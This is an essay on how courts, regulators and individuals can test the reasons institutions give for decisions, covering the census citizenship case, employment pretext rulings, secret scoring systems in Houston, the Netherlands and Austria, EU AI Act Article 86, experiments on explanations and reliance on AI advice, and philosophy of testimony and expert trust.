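A government department usually has longer to prepare its explanation than a prosecutor, who gives one in court within minutes of the decision, but it also produces more documents. In March 2018, Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said that the Justice Department had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Several states and organisations sued because they feared that households with non-citizens would avoid the census and their areas would lose seats in Congress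 and federal money.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows such a question and that the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported his choice. His reason was therefore good enough to justify the choice, but five justices refused to accept that it explained why he made it.

They relied on a record that had grown by more than 12,000 pages during the lawsuit. It showed that Ross had begun planning for the question within about a week of taking office, with no hint that he was thinking about voting rights. His staff tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the part of the Justice Department that runs the immigration courts to request the data before turning to the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers. After the Justice Department sent its request, it declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways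 of getting the same information. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived".

Roberts's argument is a comparison of probabilities. If the Justice Department had wanted the data to protect voters, it would probably have asked for them without prompting and wanted to hear about an alternative that the Census Bureau considered better and cheaper. It did neither, which is much less surprising if its letter was a favour to Ross. Roberts accepted that ministers arrive with policies they already favour and then look for legal support, and that an agency may have reasons beyond the one it states. He objected because the only reason Ross gave appeared to have played no part in the decision. Agencies have to explain themselves so that courts and the public can examine their reasons, and he thought this would be pointless if they could make the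 reasons up.

Thomas, joined by Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that the court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He argued that courts should presume officials to be honest, and that nothing in the record proved that Ross did not believe what he had said. He added that a suspicious judge could arrange the same facts to look like a conspiracy. He also warned that opponents of almost any policy could now accuse the government of pretext and demand its internal papers. Justice Samuel Alito thought that courts had no authority to review the decision, including whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones.

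The corkboard comparison is a fair warning, since Schwartzstein and Sunderam's work shows how well a story can fit facts its author has already seen. But the majority claimed less than a conspiracy theorist would. It did not claim to know why Ross wanted the question, and only had to show that the facts fitted his own account badly. The dissenters' concern about the burden is harder to dismiss, since few loan applicants or opponents of a regulation will see 12,000 pages of the other side's papers. The ruling allowed the department to try again with a better explanation, but the government soon gave up, and the 2020 census did not include the question.

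### What a disproved reason proves

The majority in the census case could stop once it disbelieved the stated reason. A person who sues an employer for discrimination usually also has to prove the real reason. The procedure resembles the one for jurors. The employee presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer gives a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee tries to show that this reason is a pretext.

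Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a halfway house for prisoners in Missouri, lost his job after a series of alleged rule violations. The trial judge found that these weren't the real reasons. The employer had overlooked worse violations by others, and Hicks's boss had provoked the quarrel that led to the dismissal. But the judge thought the boss might have had a personal grudge, and ruled against Hicks. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may conclude that it discriminated, but doesn't have to. Justice David Souter objected that this would reward employers who lie, because the employee would then have to disprove motives that nobody had mentioned.

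An example shows why the court left the conclusion open. Suppose an employer dismisses a 60-year-old man and says he was often late. Before seeing any evidence, a jury puts the chance that lateness was the real reason at 50 per cent, his age at 30 per cent, and a grudge at 20 per cent. Suppose time records contradict the employer in 5 per cent of cases when lateness was the real reason, because clocks sometimes fail, and in 40 per cent of cases when it wasn't.

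If the records contradict the employer, the chance that it dismissed the employee because of his age rises from 30 to 53 per cent, and the chance that it acted on a grudge rises from 20 to 36 per cent. The jury could then find for the employee, who only has to show that discrimination is more likely than not. But if the jury had initially put age and a grudge at 25 per cent each, the chance of age discrimination would reach only 44 per cent, and he would lose. If the records support the employer, the chance of age discrimination falls from 30 to 23 per cent.

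Some courts read *Hicks* as always requiring an employee to produce evidence of discrimination beyond proof that the employer's stated reason was false. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reading in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000). The company said it had dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old factory supervisor, for keeping poor attendance records, but he produced evidence that his records were accurate. A manager had also told him that he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower. The jury found for Reeves, and the Supreme Court held that it was entitled to do so.

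Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained that an employer's false reason for dismissing a worker is circumstantial evidence of discrimination and can be quite persuasive. The employer knows better than anyone why it dismissed the worker and would normally give a lawful reason if it had one, so a false reason makes an unlawful one more likely. The inference is weaker if the employer might have been hiding something embarrassing but lawful, such as a plan to give the job to the owner's nephew. O'Connor therefore allowed for exceptions, such as when the record conclusively reveals another, non-discriminatory reason.

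Reeves could use the company's explanation against it because the explanation referred to records he could produce. Had the company said only that he was no longer a good fit, he would have had nothing comparable to disprove, because a jury can't check that claim against a time clock. The Supreme Court had tried to prevent this problem in 1981 by requiring employers to give a reason specific enough for the employee to answer, and *Batson* quoted the same requirement for prosecutors. A jury may still hold an evasive answer against an employer.

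## Legal rights to check an automated decision

Unlike Roger Reeves, an employee who loses her job over a score from a secret formula has no records with which to dispute it. She may know her score and the pass mark but be unable to check whether the score is right. The law can require the decision-maker to tell her how it reached the score, or it can give her or somebody else the means to test it. People who have the first right often lack the second.

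### Teachers rated by a secret formula

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston school district began rating its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. It bought the scores from a software company, SAS, whose program compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the average for the same grade or course across Texas. The teacher's index was the difference from that average divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. For example, a difference of 3 points below average with a standard error of 1.5 gave an index of −2. An index below −2 put the teacher in the worst of five categories, so a teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99.

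The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. In three successive years, between 20 and 25 per cent of those teachers left. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. According to Judge Stephen Smith's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, a teacher received a general account of the method, a list of the pupils linked to her, and the share of their teaching that the district attributed to her. She didn't get the equations, the computer code or all the test results that went into her score.

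The district admitted that a teacher could not recompute her score from this information. The teachers' expert couldn't either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher. The district had no way to check the scores itself, because SAS kept its software secret from the district, and it paid nobody to audit them.

Even with the formula, a teacher would have needed other people's data. Suppose, in a much simpler system, that three teachers' pupils improve by 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 6, so the first teacher scores −2. If the third teacher's figure should have been 5, the average falls to 5 and the first teacher's score rises to −1. She couldn't have found this mistake by checking her own pupils' results. The district also told teachers that it couldn't correct one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change other teachers'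 scores.

Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted them retested. The controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director about its methods, but an appeals court held that they should also have had a chance to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger case in one respect, because chemists agree on how to detect cocaine, whereas the district admitted that academics were still arguing about how to measure a teacher's effectiveness.

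The district had asked the judge to decide the case in its favour without a trial. He let the teachers proceed with their procedural due process claim, which was that they had no fair chance to contest their scores. He rejected their other claims, holding in part that a public employer may use a blunt measure as long as it is not irrational. The surviving claim concerned whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly by its own formula, not whether the formula identified good teachers.

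The two sides settled in October 2017, before the claim went to trial (Education Week, 2017), so the teachers never got to test the formula. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the settlement in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. A loan applicant couldn't use the same argument against a private bank, because the constitutional guarantee of due process restricts only public bodies.

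### A fraud detector that the judges could not examine

The Dutch government went further than Houston by keeping its formula from the court. Its system, SyRI, combined data from tax offices, benefit agencies, local councils and other bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. It could use seventeen categories of data, including data on people's work, housing, taxes and property. If SyRI flagged someone, the government could investigate her and keep a report about her on a register for up to two years. The government did not have to tell her, but she could ask whether she was the subject of a report on the register.

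The government described SyRI to the court in outline. The program awarded points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged people whose total exceeded a threshold. Parliament had heard a few examples of these signs, such as having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. But the government withheld the list of signs and the rest of the model, because people could otherwise adjust their behaviour to avoid detection.

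In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI breached the Convention because its intrusion into private life was not proportionate to its purpose. The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could link data to fight it.

A central reason for this conclusion was that the judges couldn't verify how SyRI worked. They found it hard to see how a person could defend herself against a report without knowing what had produced it. They also couldn't tell whether the program disadvantaged poor people or immigrants, which particularly worried them because the government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. The government replied that an inspectorate had validated the model and that staff looked for people it had wrongly flagged. But the judges couldn't verify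 the validation, and they thought the human check was insufficient because the final selection was secret too. Apart from the secrecy, they objected that the law did too little to limit the data going into SyRI.

The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI used deep learning, a kind of machine learning that can find patterns no person specified. The judges couldn't examine the program, but they gave weight to what ministers had told parliament and accepted, for the purposes of the case, that it did not currently use deep learning. It seems reasonable to rely on such a statement more than on an assurance that the program is fair, because ministers risk their careers if they mislead parliament about a plain technical fact, but can sincerely believe that a program treats immigrants fairly even if nobody has checked.

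The ruling ended the SyRI law's binding effect. Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, reports that the government did not appeal. However, the judges left room for a different law, because they wrote that other legal safeguards might compensate for the lack of insight into the model. An independent inspector with full access could perhaps be such a safeguard.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

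An Austrian woman, whom the courts call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost ten euros a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, indicated that she couldn't afford it. European data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that a credit score is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

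Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and wrote that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, such as socio-demographic data. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough information. The company gave her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court. The judges thought there were clear signs that the company had given her false information, because the score it disclosed showed that her credit was very good, yet a phone company had refused her because of bad credit.

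The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. He said she needed the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

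With the list, an invented formula would have to give everyone else's scores as well as CK's. But the company would also supply the list, so it could run the invented formula on its other customers' data and write down the results. If the list hid their names to protect their privacy, CK couldn't ask them whether the scores were right. She would still need somebody to compare the list with the company's own files.

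The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether CK had to be able to check the information for herself. It argued, much as the sceptic does, that if she couldn't, her right would be "meaningless and useless", because any company could give false information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman refused on the basis of an automated score was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must therefore be faithful. It must also be concise and understandable, and show her which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the score she had received was not the one behind the refusal,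 she could demand the real one, and the company had to explain the difference.

They combined the question of whether CK must be able to check the explanation with several others, and answered by describing what the company had to explain. They did not rule that she must be able to check it. So CK has a right to a true explanation, but no general right to the formula and the list of scores, which her own court had considered the minimum for testing it. A statement about how different data would have changed her score may also tell her very little if the company's rule could be almost anything, as Günther and colleagues showed.

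### When the company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret protected it from telling CK more, and Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't settle the matter in advance. A company that wants to withhold something has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the interests on both sides in each case. The authority or court may then let the applicant see all, some or none of the protected material, but the company can't use secrecy as a reason to give her no information at all.

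A company's claim to have a trade secret may also be wrong. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it is commercially valuable because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. If a score depends mostly on age and address, and every competitor already knows how, that part of the scoring rule isn't a trade secret.

The Court of Justice described the authority's task as balancing interests, but an authority that had the formula and CK's data could also recompute her score. It could then tell her whether the explanation was right without revealing the formula. The Court of Justice left the Vienna court to decide what information the company had to give her, more than five years after the Austrian ruling that she had been told too little.

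### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK's right applies only if a computer makes the decision alone. A bank could avoid it by having an officer make the final decision, as long as he didn't simply follow the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It lets someone ask for an explanation if a decision significantly affects her, relied on a "high-risk" AI system, and, in her view, harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit assessment. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the right doesn't cover safety components in roads, energy supply and other critical infrastructure.

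She has to ask the organisation that used the system, such as the bank, not the company that built it. The bank must clearly explain the system's role in its procedure and the main elements of its decision. Suppose it answers that the program rated her a poor risk, an officer reviewed the rating, and her debts were the main factor. That may be enough, but Article 86 doesn't entitle her to the rating's formula, other applicants' results or anything else she could use to test the answer. If the bank bought the program and relies on the maker's instructions, it may not be able to test the answer either.

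It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Act's amended *Article 113* delays three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment. Article 86 is in a different chapter and isn't among the exceptions, so the general starting date applies to it. That date remained 2 August 2026, as the text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

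Formally, people have had the right under Article 86 since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duty of their makers to give users proper instructions. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody can invoke Article 86 yet. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too. Both readings seem possible, and some banks will probably rely on the first if an applicant asks before December 2027.

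### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision, so applicants don't have to show that a computer decided alone. But the reasons can be as short as those on the regulator's sample form, which is less detail than CK could expect from Dun & Bradstreet.

The applicant can check some of the facts behind the reason. If the lender relied on a credit report, it has to tell her which company supplied it, and she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the report lists a debt that she paid off years ago, she can correct that without knowing how the lender scored her. But the report won't show whether the debt was the real reason for the refusal. To find that out, she would have to sue and persuade a court to order the lender to hand over its files.

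The regulator can check a lender's stated reasons without waiting for the applicant to sue, as it did with Citibank. But applicants depend on its willingness to do this, which may change with its leadership. The duty to give accurate reasons is more durable because it comes from a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the regulation that implements it. The regulator's guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms only interprets these rules, so lenders would still owe applicants accurate reasons if the regulator withdrew it.

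### What secrecy protects

A company that has spent years developing a formula has a fair interest in keeping it from competitors. If any teacher in Houston could get SAS's code by contesting her rating, a rival company might get it through one cooperative teacher. The school district told Smith that due process didn't entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. He agreed, but said the district couldn't use trade secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. SAS could keep its formula secret, but the district would have to stop using it in a way that denied teachers a fair hearing.

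This protects the company's property, but it may deprive the public of a useful tool. One of the teachers' own experts accepted that there was fairly good evidence that the scores reflected teachers' effect on test results. If the district instead dismisses teachers based on a head teacher's impressions, nobody can recompute those either. The teachers could at least question the head teacher at a hearing, though the psychological experiments give little reason to think she would know all her reasons.

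The Dutch government's worry about people gaming the system is sometimes justified too, when people can change the data the program uses without changing what it is meant to detect. A loan applicant who learns that unpaid debts count against her and pays them off becomes a safer borrower, so telling her doesn't harm the bank. But a fraudster who learns that having several garages attracts attention can rent the next one in his cousin's name, so publishing that warning sign would make it less useful without preventing any fraud.

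That is a reason to hide some signs from the public, but a weaker reason to hide them from judges, who can keep them confidential. Human Rights Watch (2020) noted that the Dutch court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. A government might also reveal which kinds of data it uses, but not how many points each is worth. This would help people find mistakes in their records while giving fraudsters only a rough idea of what to avoid.

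A judge who examines a formula confidentially and alone may miss an error that the applicant would have noticed at once, such as the company confusing her with her sister. In lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, EU rules let the court restrict access to the secret documents, but it has to admit at least one person from each side and their lawyers, who may not use or disclose what they learn. A similar arrangement could let CK's expert examine the formula. Zero-knowledge proofs could sometimes make that examination unnecessary.

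### Who can do the checking

The table sorts these legal regimes by who can test the decider's account.

| Regime | What the person can demand | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Houston ruling, for public jobs | A real chance to find errors in her score | She or her expert |
| GDPR after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | An accurate and understandable explanation | An authority or court, in confidence if necessary |
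| American credit law | Specific and accurate reasons | The regulator, or a court if she sues |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The program's role and the main elements of the decision | Nobody, under the article itself |
| SyRI before the ruling | Whether the register contained a report about her | Neither she nor the court |

In most of these regimes, no one checks the explanation given to an individual unless she complains. CK was unusually persistent, since few people would spend years in court over a contract worth ten euros a month. Complaints this rare do little to deter false explanations unless the fines are very large.

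Suppose a company saves 5 euros each time it sends a false explanation instead of investigating what its program did. If one recipient in 10,000 complains, and every complaint about a false explanation leads to a fine, each fine has to exceed 50,000 euros to deter the company. If an authority instead checked one explanation in 100 at random and recognised every false one, a fine of just over 500 euros would be enough.

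## Whether giving reasons warrants trust in an institution

If an authority checks one letter in 100, the other 99 recipients still have to decide whether to believe theirs. Many will go by how much they trust the bank. A bank is trustworthy if it is competent and honest in the things people rely on it for, but people can also trust banks that aren't. Reasons help people place their trust well only if the reasons lead them to believe trustworthy banks more and untrustworthy ones less. If reasons make people believe every bank more, dishonest banks gain as much as honest ones.

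People's actions can also differ from their feelings. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish between how competent someone thinks a system is, how willing she is to rely on it, and whether she actually does. An applicant who tells a pollster she distrusts her bank, but never contests its refusals, is relying on it in practice.

### Reasons without content

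The best-known evidence that empty reasons work comes from an experiment at a copying machine in a New York university library. For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask 120 people who were about to use the machine for permission to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a reason, either "because I'm in a rush" or "because I have to make copies". The second reason was empty, since everyone at the machine had to make copies. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

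| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request when little is at stake, but consider the reason when agreeing takes effort. A refused loan matters more to the applicant than a small favour, so even at face value the study is not evidence that an empty reason would satisfy them.

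The result became famous as the simpler claim that any reason works as well as a good one. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to this claim in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). With small and large favours combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed when given no reason, 50 per cent when given the empty reason and 62.5 per cent when given the real one. The 12.5-point gap between no reason and the empty reason has a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily have produced it. The groups are also too small to show that empty reasons help more with small favours than with large ones.

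Gelman looked for replications and found a partial one, Valerie Folkes's 1985 paper *Mindlessness or mindfulness*. People at copying machines were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they were evidently listening. Folkes did not reproduce the original result, though she also used different wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the famous one.

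Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as a request for age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. If empty explanations made no difference, all four salad choices would fall in the empty-explanation group, rather than the group without explanations, about one time in 23 by chance. Eight of the ten people who got empty explanations also agreed that they understood how the app processed the data.

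Bad explanations can also make people rely on a program less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed a program's prediction when it came with a plausible explanation that didn't match how the program worked. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), Nourani, Roy and colleagues found that people who reviewed videos with a program's help did worse, and agreed with it less, when its explanations were inaccurate than when it gave none. These people could notice a bad explanation because they had the videos in front of them, but the loan applicant has nothing similar to compare her letter with.

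A purer test is to attach an explanation that belongs to a different case, as *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did with forecasts of a household's electricity use. The misplaced explanations raised readers' confidence about as much as the real ones did, and neither kind made their judgments more accurate. But the readers were two language models, so the result is at best weak evidence about people.

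### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

To place trust well, people need explanations that help them tell good advice from bad. Researchers test whether explanations do this by showing people a program's answers with and without them, and making sure some answers are wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced. The 308 participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), answered hard factual questions. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose science and mathematics problems the participants probably couldn't solve themselves. In one part of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used logic questions from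 the American law school entrance test.

| Experiment | Correct answers accepted, without and with an explanation | Wrong answers accepted or left uncorrected, without and with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Palod and colleagues, science problems | 60.9% → 75.0% | 53.3% → 58.4% |
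| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | 62.5% → 89.2% | 72.5% → 52.5% |

In the first three experiments, people who were given an explanation accepted more advice, both right and wrong. Whether this helps them depends on how often the adviser is right. The program that judged car prices was right three times in four, so the explanations raised the share of correct decisions from about 62 to 65 per cent. People who followed the program every time would have been right 75 per cent of the time. If the program had been right only one time in four, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered the share of correct decisions from 47.5 to 46.9 per cent.

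Palod and colleagues call explanations that argue for the program's answer "persuasive but not informative". However, participants who saw these explanations were right 58.3 per cent of the time, while those who saw only the answer were right least often, at 53.8 per cent. With 25 people in each group, it is uncertain whether the explanations helped. Another group saw arguments both for and against each answer, and accepted 67.7 per cent of the correct answers but only 46.9 per cent of the wrong ones. This suggests that a bank could help applicants more by also telling them the reasons for approving the loan.

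The logic questions are the exception in the table, probably because a reader can follow an argument about logic and notice where it fails. When Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles, the explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer. Kim and colleagues found something similar with links to sources. When participants got links but no explanation, they accepted 68.2 per cent of the wrong answers, ten percentage points fewer than when they got neither, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

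Explanations can weaken someone else's check on a decision. Hunsicker and colleagues had 218 people rate job applicants with the help of a program that scored half of the applicants far too low. People who got explanations gave ratings closer to the wrong scores. A bank that asks an officer to review its program's decisions may get a weaker review if the program gives good explanations.

Surveys can miss the harm that explanations do. According to *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), users reported more understanding and trust when written explanations accompanied a program's charts. A bank that judged its refusal letters by such ratings would consider them a success even if they mainly persuaded applicants to give up after being wrongly refused.

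### Believing what one cannot check

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs evidence that a speaker is trustworthy before believing him. David Hume argued in 1748 that our only reason to rely on what people tell us is our experience that such reports usually turn out to be true. Elizabeth Fricker defended a more modest version in *Against Gullibility* (1994), arguing that a listener should look for signs of whether the speaker is sincere and knows about the subject, but doesn't have to establish that people in general are reliable.

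Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, thought that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe one another, and that children could learn hardly anything if they had to check what they were told before believing it. C. A. J. Coady added in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has the evidence Hume asks for, because no one has personally compared more than a few reports with the facts, and most of what we call common experience came to us from other people. On this view, a listener may believe a speaker unless she has a reason to doubt him.

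Hume's standard is hard for a refused applicant to meet. She would have to compare many of the bank's letters with the real reasons behind them, which a regulator could do but she cannot. She could rely on the regulator's findings, but she would then need a reason to believe the regulator. Fricker asks for less, but the signs she has in mind are hard to find in a form letter. They may be missing even in conversation, since people who confabulate sound much like people who don't.

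Reid and Coady seem to support trusting the bank, but its interest in avoiding complaints may be a reason for doubt. Not every interest is a reason for doubt. A shop wants to sell things, yet nobody doubts its opening hours, because it would gain nothing by lying about them. Reid remarked that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. This is probably true of a dishonest bank too, because most of its letters have nothing to hide. The doubt is more serious for an applicant who has some sign that the bank had an illegal reason to refuse her, because the bank would then gain most from giving a false reason.

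The two camps will therefore often give her the same advice about a bank she has reason to suspect. They differ over someone who has just arrived in the country and knows nothing about its banks. Coady would let the newcomer believe the letter for now, while Fricker would want the newcomer to find out something about the bank first.

### Choosing between experts

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) suggests that the difficulty of explaining may be one reason we need trust, although people often assume that explanations come first and trust follows. A recipient who can't assess an institution's reasons has to look for other evidence that it deserves her trust.

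In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman described five kinds of such evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose an agency refuses a man disability benefits because its doctor thinks he can work despite his back pain, but his own doctor thinks he can't.

| Evidence | What the claimant could look at | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether the agency's doctor answered the points his own doctor made | A skilful debater may be wrong |
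| Agreement by other experts | The opinion of a second doctor | The second doctor may have copied the first |
| Other experts' assessments of the expert | Qualifications, or an inspector's report on the agency | A good doctor may have rushed this case |
| Interests and biases | Whether the agency rewards staff for refusing claims | His own doctor may want to please him |
| Past record | How often a tribunal has overturned the agency's decisions | The agency may not publish it |

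Of the items in the table, only the arguments come from the agency's explanation. The claimant could use the rest even if the agency had refused him without giving a reason. Even the arguments help him only indirectly, because he can't judge the medicine. He can notice that his own doctor relied on a scan that the agency's doctor didn't mention, which is some evidence that the agency's doctor didn't look at it.

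Goldman pointed out that extra experts add nothing if they would agree with the first one whatever he said. Suppose a second agency doctor confirms 90 per cent of correct opinions and 30 per cent of mistaken ones. Her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise the chance that an opinion is right from 50 to 75 per cent. If she signs everything, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50 per cent. The claimant needs to know which kind of second doctor the agency employs, but he can't learn that from two names on a letter.

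Goldman was more hopeful about experts' track records. A person who knows no astronomy can't follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse, but she can watch the sky to see whether the astronomer was right. No similar event will show whether the agency was right about the claimant's back. The nearest equivalent is a tribunal's decision, which is also an opinion, though from people with less reason to save the agency money.

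### Reasons written for outsiders

Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, were partly about institutions that try to win trust by publishing more. She argued that we need evidence of who is trustworthy, not simply more trust, because trusting an untrustworthy institution is a mistake. Information that people can't assess doesn't provide that evidence. She also thought that openness remedies secrecy, but that deception is the greater threat to trust. Officials who know that everyone will read their reports may write them more evasively.

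If the benefits agency published 400 pages of medical criteria, the claimant would probably be no better able to judge his refusal, but a charity's lawyer might find that the agency had ignored its own rule about scans. Foster's lawyers found the prosecutors' notes in much the same way. Disclosure can therefore support trust among people who couldn't assess it themselves, as long as someone competent assesses it and they have grounds to believe him. O'Neill favoured something similar, with informed and independent people judging an institution's work.

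C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that demanding reasons from experts can make their decisions worse. Often only other experts can appreciate an expert's best reasons. If she has to satisfy the public, she may invent reasons that outsiders will accept. Or she may stay honest but make only decisions she can justify to outsiders, which wastes part of her expertise. For example, an experienced doctor may be able to tell from how a man lowers himself into a chair that he is in severe pain. If she has to give a reason that anyone can check, she may ignore this and go by whether he can lift his arms above his head.

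Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes bias and corruption, so we have to weigh that benefit against the loss of expert judgment. Suppose fair doctors decide 90 per cent of cases correctly when they use their judgment, biased doctors decide 50 per cent correctly, and both decide 80 per cent correctly with a checklist. The checklist improves decisions overall if more than a quarter of the doctors are biased, and makes them worse if fewer are. An agency that doesn't measure how well its doctors decide can't know whether the checklist helps.

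The figure of 90 per cent may also overstate how reliable the experts are. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuitions only if their field is regular enough and they get good feedback. A benefits doctor may never hear what happened to the people she turned down. Californian prosecutors could also have used Nguyen's argument to defend their "gut reactions" to jurors, and we would have had no way to tell their expertise from prejudice.

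### A right to reasons or a good record

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them to look after their own interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Someone who knows an institution's rules can plan around them, and can later notice mistakes and hold the institution to account. This matters most with institutions, such as employers and benefits agencies, that have power over people who can't easily avoid them.

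On this account, the claimant has a complaint against an agency that refuses him without explanation, even if the refusal is correct. But a false explanation may leave him worse off than no explanation, as it does the loan applicant who raises her income for nothing. So Vredenburgh's argument, if it works, supports a right to a faithful explanation, and someone still has to check whether the explanation the claimant received is faithful.

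A professional advocate with access to the file might protect a refused applicant better than a letter would, because she can check the agency's reasoning and he can't. But there are too few advocates to handle every refusal, so he needs to know enough about his case to decide whether to look for one.

Other philosophers think we can do without explanations if decisions have a good enough record. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made this argument about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). No person could follow every step of a large simulation, but scientists may still be justified in believing its results if it reliably gets things right. They can establish its reliability by testing the program, comparing its results with known cases, and looking at how well similar methods have worked before. Alex John London argued similarly about medicine in 2019. Lithium, like paracetamol,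 works although doctors aren't sure why, and plausible theories have often led them to treatments that didn't work. London would rather have a program whose accuracy somebody has carefully measured than one with a convincing explanation.

The experiments on advice support London to some extent, because people given explanations often did worse than if they had always followed an accurate program. But a record of correct decisions requires a way to tell which decisions were correct. Doctors can see lithium's effects in patients, but a bank could only learn whether the people it refused would have repaid by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting the losses, which few banks would want to do.

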